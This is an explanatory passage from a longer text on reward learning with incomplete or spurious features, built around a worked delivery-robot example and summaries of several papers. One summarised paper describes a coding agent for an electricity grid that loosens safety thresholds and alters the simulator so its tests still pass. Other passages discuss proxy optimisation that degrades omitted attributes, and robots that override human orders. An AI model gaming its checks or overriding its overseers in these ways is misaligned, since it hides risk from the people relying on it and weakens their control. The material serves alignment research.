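| Speed | 0.62 | 0.460 | 0 |
| Clearance | 0.77 | 0.574 | 0.35 |

A robot that lacks the speed feature still has to take B, because no other route or mixture of routes has B's battery and clearance scores. The same is true of a robot that lacks the battery feature. The teaching risk cannot reflect this, because it depends only on the weights and on A, not on which policies exist. It would therefore still be 0.77 if clearance were always 1 minus speed, even though leaving out clearance would then do no harm.

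Much of the slack comes from using the diameter, 1.149, when B and D are only 0.7 apart. Replacing 1.149 with 0.7 gives a bound of 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, which is exact. But to calculate the distance between B and D, the designer needs to know each route's clearance.

The theorem bounds how much worse the robot does than the human, which equals the value loss only if her policy is optimal. It also requires the robot to match her features in the current task. When B closes and the robot uses its learned reward to pick D, it has no demonstration to match, so the theorem gives no bound.

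### When the best demonstration is a risky one

A human who acts optimally may teach such a robot less well than a more cautious human would. Haug and colleagues show this with a corridor of five cells, worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right (before scaling the weights to length 1). The robot can start in any cell and must move left or right at every step, but it can tell only whether it is in the middle cell.

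The best policy walks to the right-hand end and then alternates between the last two cells. Its mirror image walks to the left-hand end and alternates between the first two. Both spend the same discounted time in the middle cell, so a robot that matches the demonstration may learn either one. With γ = 0.9, the average value is 6.20 for the best policy and −6.20 for its mirror image.

Suppose the human instead walks to the middle and alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right. This policy is worth 2.09 and its mirror image −2.09. Her own performance is worse, but the worst deterministic policy the robot could learn from her is much better. The teaching risk is 1 in both cases because the robot's only feature carries no weight. The cases differ in how far apart in value two policies can be when they look the same to the robot.

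Few people would demonstrate a task badly on purpose, and the demonstrator in this example would also have to know which feature the robot lacks. The example still shows designers that better demonstrations don't always lower the worst-case loss when a feature is missing.

### How loose the bound is in practice

In 2018, Haug and colleagues used grids of 20 by 20 cells to test how risk relates to performance. They grouped the cells into blocks of four, with one feature for each of the 100 blocks. For every number of observed features from 1 to 100, they drew five random matrices A and trained a robot with the projection algorithm to match an optimal policy. The weights were also random. They repeated this for three discount factors.

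The robots' performance varied less as the teaching risk fell, which supports using the risk to measure how badly a robot could perform. But the risk doesn't predict how well a particular robot will perform, since many performed well at a fairly high risk. The researchers also call their bound "overly conservative in general".

Robots with a high risk did better when γ was larger. The paper's explanation is that a patient robot only needs to know where one rewarding place is, even if it is far away. A robot that discounts heavily has to reach rewarding places quickly, so it needs to know where they all are.

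The risk also falls slowly as features are added. If a random matrix has no preferred direction, a robot that observes n of 100 dimensions has an average squared risk of 1 − n/100. The risk is about 0.71 with 50 dimensions, 0.5 with 75, and 0.1 with 99. A designer who picks features for a reason should do better, since a few features may have most of the weight.

### Who can compute the risk

The robot cannot compute the teaching risk because it depends on the human's true weights, including those on features the robot doesn't have. In the paper, the teacher computes it and uses the result to decide which feature to give the robot next. She knows the environment, the matrix A and her own weights exactly. But someone who could write down all her weights could give them to the robot directly and skip inverse reinforcement learning.

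A designer can still use the theorem by assuming a limit on the missing weights. In the original units, ρ × diameter is the length of the missing part of the weight vector times the diameter. If the absolute weights sum to 1 and the missing features carry at most a tenth of the total, that length is at most 0.1. With three features and γ = 0.9, the diameter is at most 17.3, so this part of the loss is at most 1.73. Under the same assumption, the remainder bound gives 1.0, which is tighter. For a single missing feature, the remainder bound is √k times tighter whenever the diameter is at its maximum.

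Both figures depend on a judgement about something the robot has never recorded. A narrow posterior is not evidence that the feature list is complete.

### When the loss has no limit

Every bound so far requires features to lie in a fixed range. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, remove this assumption and ask how bad an incomplete objective can be. In their model, a state s is a list of L attributes, and the human's utility U rises with every attribute. A resource constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits which states are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so lowering one attribute always frees resources for another. Each attribute k has a lower limit b_k.

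The robot receives a proxy, an objective that depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of them. It then changes the world until the proxy is as high as it can go. If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lower limit. If one were still above its limit, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

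Hitting the lower limit may not hurt much if the limit is high. Their main theorem gives the exact condition under which it is guaranteed to hurt. The condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of possible states worth at least u to the human is compact, which here means closed and bounded in every attribute. If it holds, then for every u, every incomplete proxy and every omitted attribute, a low enough lower limit on that attribute guarantees that the robot ends up in a state worth u or less to the human. If any of these sets is not compact, the guarantee fails for some incomplete proxy and some way of optimising it.

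The proof of harm is short:

1. Among the possible states worth at least u, choose one where the proxy is highest. A compact set always contains such a state.
2. Lower an omitted attribute slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy. This is possible if the omitted attribute's lower limit is low enough.
3. The proxy is now higher than in any state worth at least u. A robot that pushes the proxy to its maximum must therefore leave that set.

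For example, suppose a delivery robot divides a budget of 2 between speed x and clearance y, and the human's utility is 2 − e^(−x) − e^(−y). Each extra unit of either attribute is worth less to her than the one before. The best division is 1 and 1. A robot with speed as its only goal gives up as much clearance as it can:

| Lower limit on clearance | Final speed | Human's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.26 |
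| 0 | 2 | 0.86 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.77 |
| −3 | 5 | −18.1 |
| −5 | 7 | −146 |

Negative clearance could represent contact with a person, with more negative values meaning greater force. The robot gains one unit of speed for each unit of clearance it gives up, but the damage to the person grows exponentially.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a sufficient condition for compactness based on sensitivity, the utility an attribute adds per unit of resources, or (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ). Each attribute's sensitivity must fall towards zero as that attribute grows. Utility and the constraint must also be sums of separate terms, one per attribute, and each attribute must use at least some fixed amount of resources per unit. The example meets all of these requirements, and the sensitivity of speed is e^(−x), which falls towards zero as x grows.

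When the reward is a weighted sum of features, as in most inverse reinforcement learning, the damage from a missing feature depends on which one is missing. Suppose the human values speed at 0.4 per unit and clearance at 0.5, and the robot has a budget of 2 units to divide between them. If the robot's reward omits clearance, the robot maximises speed, and each unit it moves from clearance to speed lowers the human's reward by 0.1. If its reward omits speed instead, each unit it moves from speed to clearance raises her reward by 0.1, so not every incomplete goal is harmful.

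Their own example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Diversity, like engagement, is costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each and diversity and well-being at 6.4 each, so that utility is 18.8. The system then raises revenue and engagement and lowers diversity and well-being, keeping the two attributes in each pair equal. Utility climbs to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls to 14.1 when diversity and well-being reach zero. A designer who watched only while utility was rising would conclude that the proxy works.

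Utility stops falling once the omitted attribute reaches zero, because under a limit on the attributes' squares, pushing it below zero frees no resources. The loss can be unlimited, as in the theorem, only if the robot can always gain more by making the omitted attribute worse.

### Why the finite bounds still hold

In the delivery example, the loss is finite for any fixed lower limit. With a limit of 0, the human ends up 0.40 below her best possible utility. "Arbitrarily low" describes what happens as the lower limit decreases. The diameter in the teaching-risk bound would then grow without limit, and so would the bound. The remainder bound would also grow, because no fixed ε could cover every state. The "arbitrarily low" result is therefore consistent with both bounds.

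A designer who scales clearance to run from 0 to 1 has to decide what 0 means. If it means passing within ten centimetres of a person, a near miss and a collision get the same score. The true reward then depends on something the clipped feature leaves out, and a bound computed from a range of 0 to 1 does not limit the loss from a collision. The designer should check that the bottom of the scale covers the worst outcome the robot can physically cause.

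Optimisation also changes how likely the worst case is. A robot whose reward omits a feature might raise or lower that feature, and the finite bounds allow for both. When features compete for the same resources, a stronger planner will find more ways to raise the others by lowering the omitted one.

### Remedies that work in the model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that some changes to the set-up avoid this outcome. They assume throughout that utility is concave (gains diminish), the constraint is convex, and the compactness condition holds.

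If the proxy is the human's utility with the omitted attributes held fixed, and the robot keeps each of those attributes at its starting value, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain for the human. This is difficult because the robot must avoid affecting things that nobody has listed. The researchers note that existing attempts restrict changes to the state of the world as a whole, and they expect this to remain hard to do reliably. The delivery robot would have to keep its clearance constant without being able to measure it.

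The human can instead revise the proxy at regular intervals. This doesn't help against the worst possible robot, which might destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for almost no gain in the proxy. The most she can guarantee against such a robot is a gain of zero, by switching it off at once. So the model also assumes that the robot is efficient and lowers an omitted attribute only to raise one in the proxy.

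With an efficient robot, the human should build the proxy from the attributes that are currently most sensitive. Close enough to the current state, any improvement in this proxy then raises her utility, because resources move from attributes that matter less at the margin to ones that matter more. In the delivery example, suppose speed starts at 0.5 and clearance at 1.5. Their sensitivities are 0.61 and 0.22, so she can safely ask for more speed. Her utility rises from 1.17 to 1.26, where both attributes equal 1 and their marginal values are equal. Unless she stops the robot there, her utility starts to fall.

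This works only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how often she checks on it and doesn't interfere with her ability to change its goal. She must also recognise when an attribute she left out has become important.

Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. At each step, the proxy contains the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the robot holds all the others fixed. Repeating this leads to the best possible state for the human. The combination requires the robot to meet the assumptions of both remedies.

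### Catastrophe with bounded rewards

A newer result shows that limiting the range of the reward doesn't by itself prevent catastrophe. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the agent reached them. The true reward lies between −1 and 1, so the loss can't exceed 2. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold, which is no higher than the performance of the best policy that uses no information about the environment or the designer's goals. In their settings, such a policy is useless but harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies on the floor.

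They ask how much information about the true reward the designer must supply for a highly capable agent to stay above the threshold T:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × KL(T, q)

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome it aims for. The number q is roughly the average true reward from optimising an arbitrary objective, plus half its standard deviation. KL(T, q) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities T and q. The factor 1/p appears because the designer cannot know which good outcomes will be attainable, so must supply information about many.

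With T = 0.5 and q = 0.01, the divergence is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is easy to supply. Marklund and colleagues argue that real tasks need far more, because specifying one outcome might take terabytes and the designer might need to cover millions or billions of them. But their formula depends on the information needed to pick out some safe outcome, which may be much less than a full description of one. The requirement in practice therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes are, which the paper doesn't measure.

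The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one reveals nothing about another. By contrast, a reward that is a weighted sum of 100 known features can be described closely in 1,000 bits, using ten bits for each weight. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share the same reward but still treats the groups as independent. Both theorems concern the case where no manageable list of features captures what the human wants, so they do not undermine the finite bounds for a robot with nearly complete features.

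The paper's example of an omitted attribute involves a coding agent for an electricity grid. The agent is scored on the number of power cuts and on whether its software passes simulated tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Fewer shutdowns raise its score but make a catastrophic blackout more likely. The designer could patch this fault, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many such faults to list in advance.

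Limiting how hard the agent optimises can make even a poor objective useful. However little information the designer supplies, some proxy and some positive amount of optimisation pressure provably do better than the uninformed policy, provided that the best uninformed policies don't always turn out equally good. The theorem uses the same kind of penalty for departing from a starting policy as the earlier example with λ, and the pressure is 1/λ.

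The delivery robot shows a similar pattern if it starts from the human's own habits. Suppose D's battery saving is 0.8 instead of 0.7, and the robot's learned reward counts only battery. If the robot exactly copies the slightly unreliable human (β = 10), its deliveries are worth 0.620 on average. A pressure of 5 raises this to 0.626, mainly because the robot takes B more often. The average falls to 0.591 at a pressure of 20, and to 0.377 at 50, where the robot takes D on more than four deliveries in five. The theorem guarantees that some pressure helps, but finding it requires a way to measure what the proxy leaves out.

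## Choosing between too few features and too many

A designer who worries about missing features can include every feature that might matter and let the robot learn which ones do. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli and colleagues recommend erring on the side of too many features, based on a model in which a human gives orders and the robot decides whether to follow them.

### Orders that the robot may ignore

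In each round the robot faces a new set of actions, and the human, who knows her own weights, orders one of them. She orders better actions more often, according to the formula with β, but sometimes makes mistakes. The robot estimates her weights from all her orders so far and takes the action that scores highest under that estimate, even if she ordered another. Its autonomy advantage is the extra reward that this earns on average:

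Δ = E[reward of the robot's action − reward of the ordered action]

If the human's performance is measured by her orders, Δ is the negative of the shortfall. Δ can't exceed her value loss, which is what a robot gains by always taking the best action. The slightly unreliable human in the delivery example (β = 10) gives orders worth 0.62 on average, while route B is worth 0.66, so a robot that knew her weights would gain 0.04 per delivery by ignoring 47% of her orders.

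Milli and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative for a robot that acts on the posterior mean of the weights, provided its prior, its features and its model of her mistakes are all correct. The proof is short:

1. The reward is a weighted sum, so an action's expected reward, given all the orders so far, is the posterior mean of the weights times the action's features.
2. The robot takes the action with the highest expected reward.
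3. The ordered action is one of the options, so its expected reward can't be higher.

The best robot obeys every order only if the human never makes mistakes. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot eventually gains by not always obeying, though it also learns more slowly from her orders. The guarantee holds on average over the people the prior describes, so someone with unusual preferences could still do better with a robot that always obeyed.

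### The simulation

Milli and colleagues then simulated robots with the wrong features. Each simulated human cared about ten features, with weights drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each round offered ten actions, whose feature values came from the same distribution. The human was fairly unreliable, with β = 0.5 (the paper uses the inverse, 2). The robot acted on the maximum-likelihood weights instead of the posterior mean, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it.

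Robots with irrelevant features still did better than obedient robots, and their advantage converged to the maximum. They also obeyed more often than a robot with the correct features. Robots with missing features obeyed less often than they should have, and their advantage could turn negative.

Irrelevant features do no lasting harm here because the true weights, with zeros for the extra features, are still among the candidates. A consistent estimator will converge to them as data accumulate. Until then, the extra features give the robot more ways to explain an order as correct. With one feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature can be best among the ten, whatever its weight. With nine or more random features, each of the ten is best under some weights, so the robot can find weights that make any first order correct and follow it.

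When a feature is missing, none of the candidate weights are right. The robot attributes the missing feature's influence to the human's mistakes or to other features. Suppose the delivery robot lacks the clearance feature and fits unrestricted weights to the unreliable human's orders. It estimates −0.19 for speed and 0.15 for battery, although the true weights are 0.4 and 0.1. Because B and D look the same to it, it concludes that she likes each of them less than C. It therefore always takes C, which is worth 0.61. It follows 32% of her orders instead of 53%, and its advantage is −0.01 instead of 0.04.

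The simulation is simple enough that the long-run loss from missing features can be calculated. The robot eventually learns the right relative weights for its remaining features, and the missing features average zero over the actions it picks. If a random action is worth zero on average, the robot earns √(1 − ρ²) times the reward of the best actions, where ρ is the teaching risk. If five of ten equally weighted features are missing, ρ is 0.71 and the robot earns 71% of that reward. The human would then be better off with an obedient robot if her own orders earn more than 71%.

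Milli and colleagues conclude that it is far better to have too many features than too few. But their simulation favours extra features in two ways. It draws all features independently, so an irrelevant feature never correlates with a relevant one. The robot also chooses among actions like those it learned from, so it can't push an irrelevant feature to an extreme. (They also propose a test for missing features, which the next section covers.)

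### The price of a longer list

Extra features increase the number of demonstrations needed, even when they are independent of the relevant ones. The table shows how many demonstrations the earlier bounds require for γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence.

| Bound | 8 features | 80 features | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Hoeffding count | 28,800 | 40,400 | 1.4 times |
| Syed and Schapire | 1,038,000 | 1,453,000 | 1.4 times |
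| Abbeel and Ng | 923,000 | 12.9 million | 14 times |

Learning the weights is harder than estimating feature totals. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) prove an error bound for weights learned from pairwise comparisons. The bound grows with √((k + ln(1/δ))/n), where k is the number of features and n the number of comparisons. Going from 8 features to 80 takes about 7.5 times as many comparisons to keep the same bound.

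At the extreme, the robot could have a separate feature for every state and action. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) proves that the number of samples needed to estimate the set of compatible rewards then grows at least with the square of the number of states. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) proves an upper limit on the number of samples its own method needs, and this limit grows only slightly faster than the square.

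Longer feature lists also loosen the worst-case bound, which equals the largest gap in any feature. The bound was 0.10 for the robot that uses B on 80% of deliveries and A on 20%, while the human always takes B. If the designer adds a feature that is 1 when a route passes the reception desk, which only A and C do, the gap in that feature is 0.2 and the bound doubles. The actual loss is still 0.028, because the human doesn't care about the desk.

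In Syed and Schapire's game, adding the same irrelevant feature makes the robot itself perform worse. Before the feature was added, their method beat the human by 0.086 per delivery when she split her deliveries evenly between A and C. The guaranteed margin now falls to zero, because she passes the desk every time and no policy can beat her on that feature. The only policy that matches her on every feature is her own mixture of A and C, so the whole gain is lost.

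A longer list also biases a uniform prior against rewards dominated by one feature. The chance that one feature has more than half of the total weight falls from 6% with 8 features to 0.05% with 16, so a Bayesian robot needs much stronger evidence to conclude that one feature outweighs all the others combined.

### Features that merely go along with what people want

An irrelevant feature is a more serious problem when it correlates with a relevant one. Suppose the delivery robot also records how much of each route has carpet, and in this building the carpet score equals the clearance score on every route. The robot can learn from the human's orders that the two weights add up to 0.5, but not how that total is divided between them. A learner that prefers small weights gives each feature a weight of 0.25.

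The robot then moves to a building where the carpet lies in the narrow corridors, so carpet equals 1 minus clearance. If the four routes are otherwise the same, the two weights cancel and the robot ignores clearance. It takes route A and loses 0.14. Its teaching risk is zero because it has every feature she cares about, so the bounds for missing features don't reveal the problem.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used simulated robots to test how severe this problem can be. They generated up to 324 recordings by mixing an expert's actions with random ones, and used the true reward to decide which recording in each pair was better. They trained a neural network to learn a reward from all 52,326 pairs, then trained a policy on that reward.

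| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

Under each learned reward, the policy trained on it scored higher than the policy trained on the true reward, so the poor results weren't due to a failure of training. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Joint speed was slightly correlated with reward in the recordings, although the true reward doesn't depend on it. This correlation hardly affected the learned reward's accuracy on new pairs, but a policy trained to maximise that reward could spin far faster than anything in the recordings. Performance fell almost linearly as the number of irrelevant features grew, and removing them all improved it drastically.

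Removing irrelevant features did not help in the feeding task, where the main error involved a relevant feature. In most recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward a lower signed difference between spoon and mouth. As a result, the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

Tien and colleagues also tested the opposite mistake by hiding some of the features that the preferences depended on, including what happened to the food. Success at feeding fell from 97% to 4%. A robot trained on the true reward with the same limited view still succeeded 99% of the time, so the drop came from learning the reward. The network had put more weight on a joint angle and other irrelevant inputs. A missing feature therefore makes irrelevant ones more dangerous, and a designer's long list can include irrelevant features while still omitting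 one that matters.

These results support Milli and colleagues' warning about missing features, but they don't support the idea that extra features are safe. The designer's choice of features matters more than the number added. In the scratching task, the network had all the information it needed about position and force, but it failed until the researchers added a feature that recorded whether a scratch had occurred.

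### When more data doesn't help

In the feeding task, going from 780 comparisons to 52,326 raised success from 6% to 60%, but in the reaching task it rose only from 4% to 10%. Moya and colleagues explain why data alone may not be enough. For small differences in reward, they prove that with unlimited comparisons the learned weights are proportional to

Σ⁻¹μ

Here μ is the average difference in features between the preferred option and the rejected one, and Σ is the average product of those differences. An irrelevant feature generally keeps some weight if the preferred options have more of it on average, or if it correlates with a relevant feature.

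The theorem holds "generically", which allows exceptions, so it doesn't contradict the simulation, in which the weights on irrelevant features went to zero. If the human's choices follow exactly the formula that the robot fits, and depend only on the relevant features, the two effects cancel and the weight on an irrelevant feature is zero. The estimator is then consistent, as Milli and colleagues assumed.

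The cancellation fails if an irrelevant feature helps to predict her choices even after the robot has accounted for the relevant ones, which can happen when the robot's formula is slightly wrong. Suppose she cares about clearance only up to half a metre, but the robot's reward keeps rising beyond that. A feature that records whether two people could walk side by side may then improve the robot's predictions, and it will keep some weight no matter how many orders the robot sees.

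The post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* describes a test in which a neural network learned from data where irrelevant features correlated with quality, then judged pairs where that correlation was reversed. The network's accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training data grew from 2,000 pairs to 128,000, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Recent studies of language models find such features in real preference data too. *UNMASK* (2026), a method that searches for surface cues, found that apologetic refusals predicted people's verdicts with an odds ratio of 161 in the safety part of a standard benchmark. None of this newer evidence comes from robots, whose designers usually choose a short list of features by hand.

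### Conditions for a safe long list

Extra features become harmless as the amount of data grows if the estimator is consistent and each irrelevant feature varies independently of the relevant ones in the data. The data must also cover the range of feature values that the robot can reach once it optimises the reward.

The more strongly two features are correlated, the more data is needed to estimate their weights. In ordinary linear regression, a correlation of r between two features multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by 1/(1 − r²). A correlation of 0.9 therefore requires about 5 times as much data as no correlation for the same precision, and a correlation of 0.99 requires about 50 times as much. If the correlation is perfect, as between carpet and clearance in the first building, no amount of such data can determine the two weights separately.

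Drawing data from more sources can add variety. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) argues that irrelevant features are more likely to emerge when the compared texts come from a few pairs of language models than when they come from a large and diverse pool. For the delivery robot, this would mean collecting orders in several buildings. In a preliminary trial, Tien and colleagues collected comparisons of a robot's own behaviour as it learned, but performance was still poor after 50 rounds.

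The designer can also break the correlation deliberately. Moya and colleagues add ties, which are pairs of equally good options that differ in irrelevant features, and randomly label one option in each pair as better. The robot can't predict a random label, so it learns to put less weight on those features. When ties made up a quarter of the data, the neural network's accuracy under reversed correlations rose to about 70%. A small language model that recommended hotels improved from 64% to 87%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary pairs.

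Some ties help more than others. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) picked the ties where the trained model most strongly preferred one option, since a strong preference between equally good options shows that the model relies on something irrelevant. In another version of the hotel task, 500 ties picked this way gave 92.1% accuracy under reversed correlations, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones. The delivery robot's designer could ask the human to compare two routes that differ only in carpet. But someone has to judge that the options are equally good, and if they wrongly declared a tie between routes that differ in clearance, the robot would learn to ignore clearance.

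Another approach is to start with many candidate features and discard most of them. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) builds candidates from powers and products of the state variables, then keeps those whose totals over each demonstration correlate with that demonstration's probability. The designer doesn't have to guess which features matter. But correlation cannot distinguish carpet from clearance in the first building, so the designer still needs demonstrations from a place where the two differ.

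## Detecting a missing feature and adding it

A robot that lacks a feature can still find weights that explain everything the human does. Without clearance, the delivery robot can put weights of 0.2 on speed and 0.8 on battery, which give route B a score of 0.68, A 0.66 and C 0.28. B then ties with D for the best score, so the human's choice of B looks perfectly rational and gives the robot no evidence that a feature is missing. Before relying on a test for missing features, a designer should check whether the human's behaviour can reveal them.

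### When behaviour can reveal the gap

Haug and colleagues prove, under a condition that the delivery task doesn't meet, that if the teaching risk is above zero, a policy that is optimal for the human is suboptimal under every reward the robot can build from its own features, except the all-zero reward, which makes every policy optimal (Proposition 1). When that condition holds, a robot could detect any missing feature that matters by checking whether an expert's behaviour is optimal under some weighting of the features it has.

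The condition is that the set of feature expectations that policies can achieve must be a solid shape with a smooth surface. Suppose there are two features and the achievable points fill a disc of radius 1. If the true weights are (0.6, 0.8), the best point is also (0.6, 0.8). A robot that records only the first feature sees the human score 0.6 on it. She could have scored 1 if she liked the feature, or −1 if she disliked it. Her behavior is not optimal in either case, so a feature must be missing.

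A task with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, and its achievable points form a shape with flat faces and corners. At a corner, the same policy is best under a range of weightings, some of which may put no weight on the missing feature. Route B is a corner, since it is the best route under every non-negative weighting of speed and battery that puts enough weight on battery relative to speed.

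Haug and colleagues' Theorem 2 limits how suboptimal the human can look. There are always some weights of length 1 on the robot's features under which her optimal policy falls short of the best one by at most

diameter × ‖A‖ × ρ / √(1 − ρ²)

Here ρ and A are the teaching risk and the feature matrix from the earlier bound, and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches any vector. The proof takes three steps:

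1. The human's policy is optimal, so under her true weights no other policy scores higher.
2. Split those weights into a part that the robot's features cannot register, of length ρ, and a visible part, of length √(1 − ρ²). The invisible part favours her policy over any other by at most ρ × diameter, so the visible part can favour another policy by no more than that.
3. Rewrite the visible part as weights on the robot's own features and rescale them to length 1. This multiplies the difference by at most ‖A‖/√(1 − ρ²).

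For the robot without the clearance feature, the limit is 1.39, although no two routes can differ by more than 0.76 under weights of length 1 on speed and battery. The weights from the proof are about (0.97, 0.24), and with them A beats B by 0.27. But the robot can choose other weights, and with (0.2, 0.8) the shortfall is zero.

The theorem implies that a feature with little weight causes little misfit, so some undetected features are nearly harmless. But to trust a test that finds no missing feature, a designer would need a guarantee that an important missing feature makes the human look suboptimal by at least some minimum amount. No such guarantee holds for finite tasks in general, because the misfit with the four routes is zero even at a teaching risk of 0.77.

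More varied situations make detection easier. If B closes and the human takes C, a robot without the clearance feature cannot explain her choice with non-negative weights, because A is both faster and better for the battery than C. Either she made a mistake or she cares about something the robot doesn't record. One day with B closed is therefore more informative than any number of ordinary days on which the robot checks only whether her choice is optimal.

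The robot can also detect that she keeps taking B and never D, although every weighting of speed and battery makes the two equally likely. For this check, the robot must record which route she took and not only the feature totals, because those are identical for B and D.

### Counting orders that no weights can explain

Milli and colleagues propose a test for a robot that receives orders and may ignore them. The robot obeys for a trial period. After each order, it asks what it would have done if that had been the first order it ever received. It computes the maximum-likelihood weights from that order alone and checks whether the action they favour is the one the human ordered. After the trial, it looks at the share of orders that pass:

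- If the share is below 1 − ε, for some small ε, the robot keeps obeying.
- Otherwise it starts to act on its own estimate of the weights, using all the orders so far.

The test works because a maximum-likelihood robot follows a first order whenever some weights make that order the best action. Scaling up such weights raises the order's probability, under the formula with β, towards 1. If the limit on the length of the weights is large enough, the most likely weights give the order a probability above one half, which makes it the robot's preferred action. An order fails the test only if it is dominated, meaning that no weights make it best.

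A Bayesian robot that acts on the posterior mean lacks this property because its prior can outweigh a single order. Milli and colleagues consider this a reason to prefer the cruder estimate, although the Bayesian robot does better when its model is correct.

In their 2017 simulation, the robot used the first ten orders as its trial. It earned more than a maximum-likelihood robot without the test when features were missing, and did equally well when none were.

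For the delivery robot, the test result depends heavily on what the designer already knows about the weights. If the weights are unrestricted and ties count as passes, every route is best under some weighting of speed and battery. Even C is best for someone who dislikes both speed and saving battery. The robot therefore passes every order, and the missing feature goes undetected. If the designer knows that the weights are non-negative, C is a dominated order and the robot fails it. The slightly unreliable human (β = 10) orders C on 32% of deliveries, so a trial of ten orders includes at least one failure 98% of the time. A robot with the clearance feature passes every order. But if the human were perfectly reliable and always ordered B, both robots would pass.

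A long feature list also weakens the test. In the simulation, nine features are enough to explain any first order, so a robot that lacks one of the ten relevant features passes the test in every trial. That robot still earns about 95% of the best possible reward on average in the long run, because the ten weights come from the same distribution. The loss would be much larger if the human cared mostly about the missing feature.

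Irrelevant features can also hide a missing one. Suppose the delivery robot that lacks the clearance feature also records the number of windows along each route, and C has the most. A liking for windows would now explain every order of C, so the trial again finds nothing. The long feature lists that Milli and colleagues recommend therefore make it harder to notice that an important feature is still missing.

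### Inferring how rational the human seems

The robot can also infer the human's rationality, β. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) has it maintain a joint posterior over β and the weights. If some weights explain the human's behaviour well, a high β makes that behaviour probable. If no weights do, a high β makes it very improbable under all of them, so the best fit is a low β, which treats her as acting nearly at random. A low β under every candidate weighting is therefore a warning that the features may be incomplete.

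This works only if the weights have a fixed length. With length 1, a robot with all three features infers a β of 6.5 from the unreliable human's choices. The robot without the clearance feature infers 2.5.

The lower value is ambiguous, though. A robot with all three features would also infer 2.5 from a careless human who had the same true weights but a β of 3.8 instead of 10 on the original scale. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose. The designer can reduce this ambiguity by first measuring β on a task where the robot surely has every relevant feature.

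A perfectly reliable human gives the robot no warning that it lacks the clearance feature. If she always takes B, the robot can at best predict B and D with equal probability. A very high β brings it closest to that prediction, so it infers that its model explains her choices well.

Inferring β does not fix the VaR bound either. As the unreliable human makes more deliveries, the joint posterior narrows to a single set of weights and a single β, both computed from the wrong features. The robot then takes C and loses 0.05 per delivery, while its bound again approaches zero. The designer therefore has to look to the inferred β, rather than the bound, for a warning that the features may be wrong.

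Bobu and colleagues tested the idea on a robot arm with seven joints that carries a cup from a shelf to a table. Its features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. Twelve people guided the arm by hand, with different instructions in four situations:

| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | Correct weights and a high β from 10 of 12 demonstrations |
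| Keep the cup away from their body | No | A low β under all weights |
| The same, from another starting position | No | From some demonstrations, a high β and a concern for the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration, the right one from all twelve |

The starting position changed the result because some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently interpreted these as attempts to avoid the laptop. Other people took the shortest path around their own body and ignored the laptop, and their demonstrations produced a low β. With all twelve combined, the robot was less confident than in the laptop task but still slightly favoured the laptop explanation.

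In the table task, the feature added up the cup's height at every point of the path, so the ideal path dropped to the table immediately and then slid along it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which seemed more natural. The robot had a feature for the cup's height, but its formula didn't match what people meant by it. A low β can therefore indicate a badly defined feature as well as a missing one.

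### When a person pushes the robot

People also correct robots by pushing them as they move. Computing a joint posterior takes too long for this, so Bobu and colleagues estimate β directly from each push. They assume that the person first decides which feature values the path should have and then applies a push u to achieve them. Under weights θ, every push that produces those values scores the same on the features, so θ cancels out of the comparison and only the effort remains. The log-likelihood of the push is then approximately

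−βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) + (k/2) ln β + a constant

where u* is the smallest push that would have produced the same feature values, λ is the cost of effort and k is the number of dimensions of the push. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

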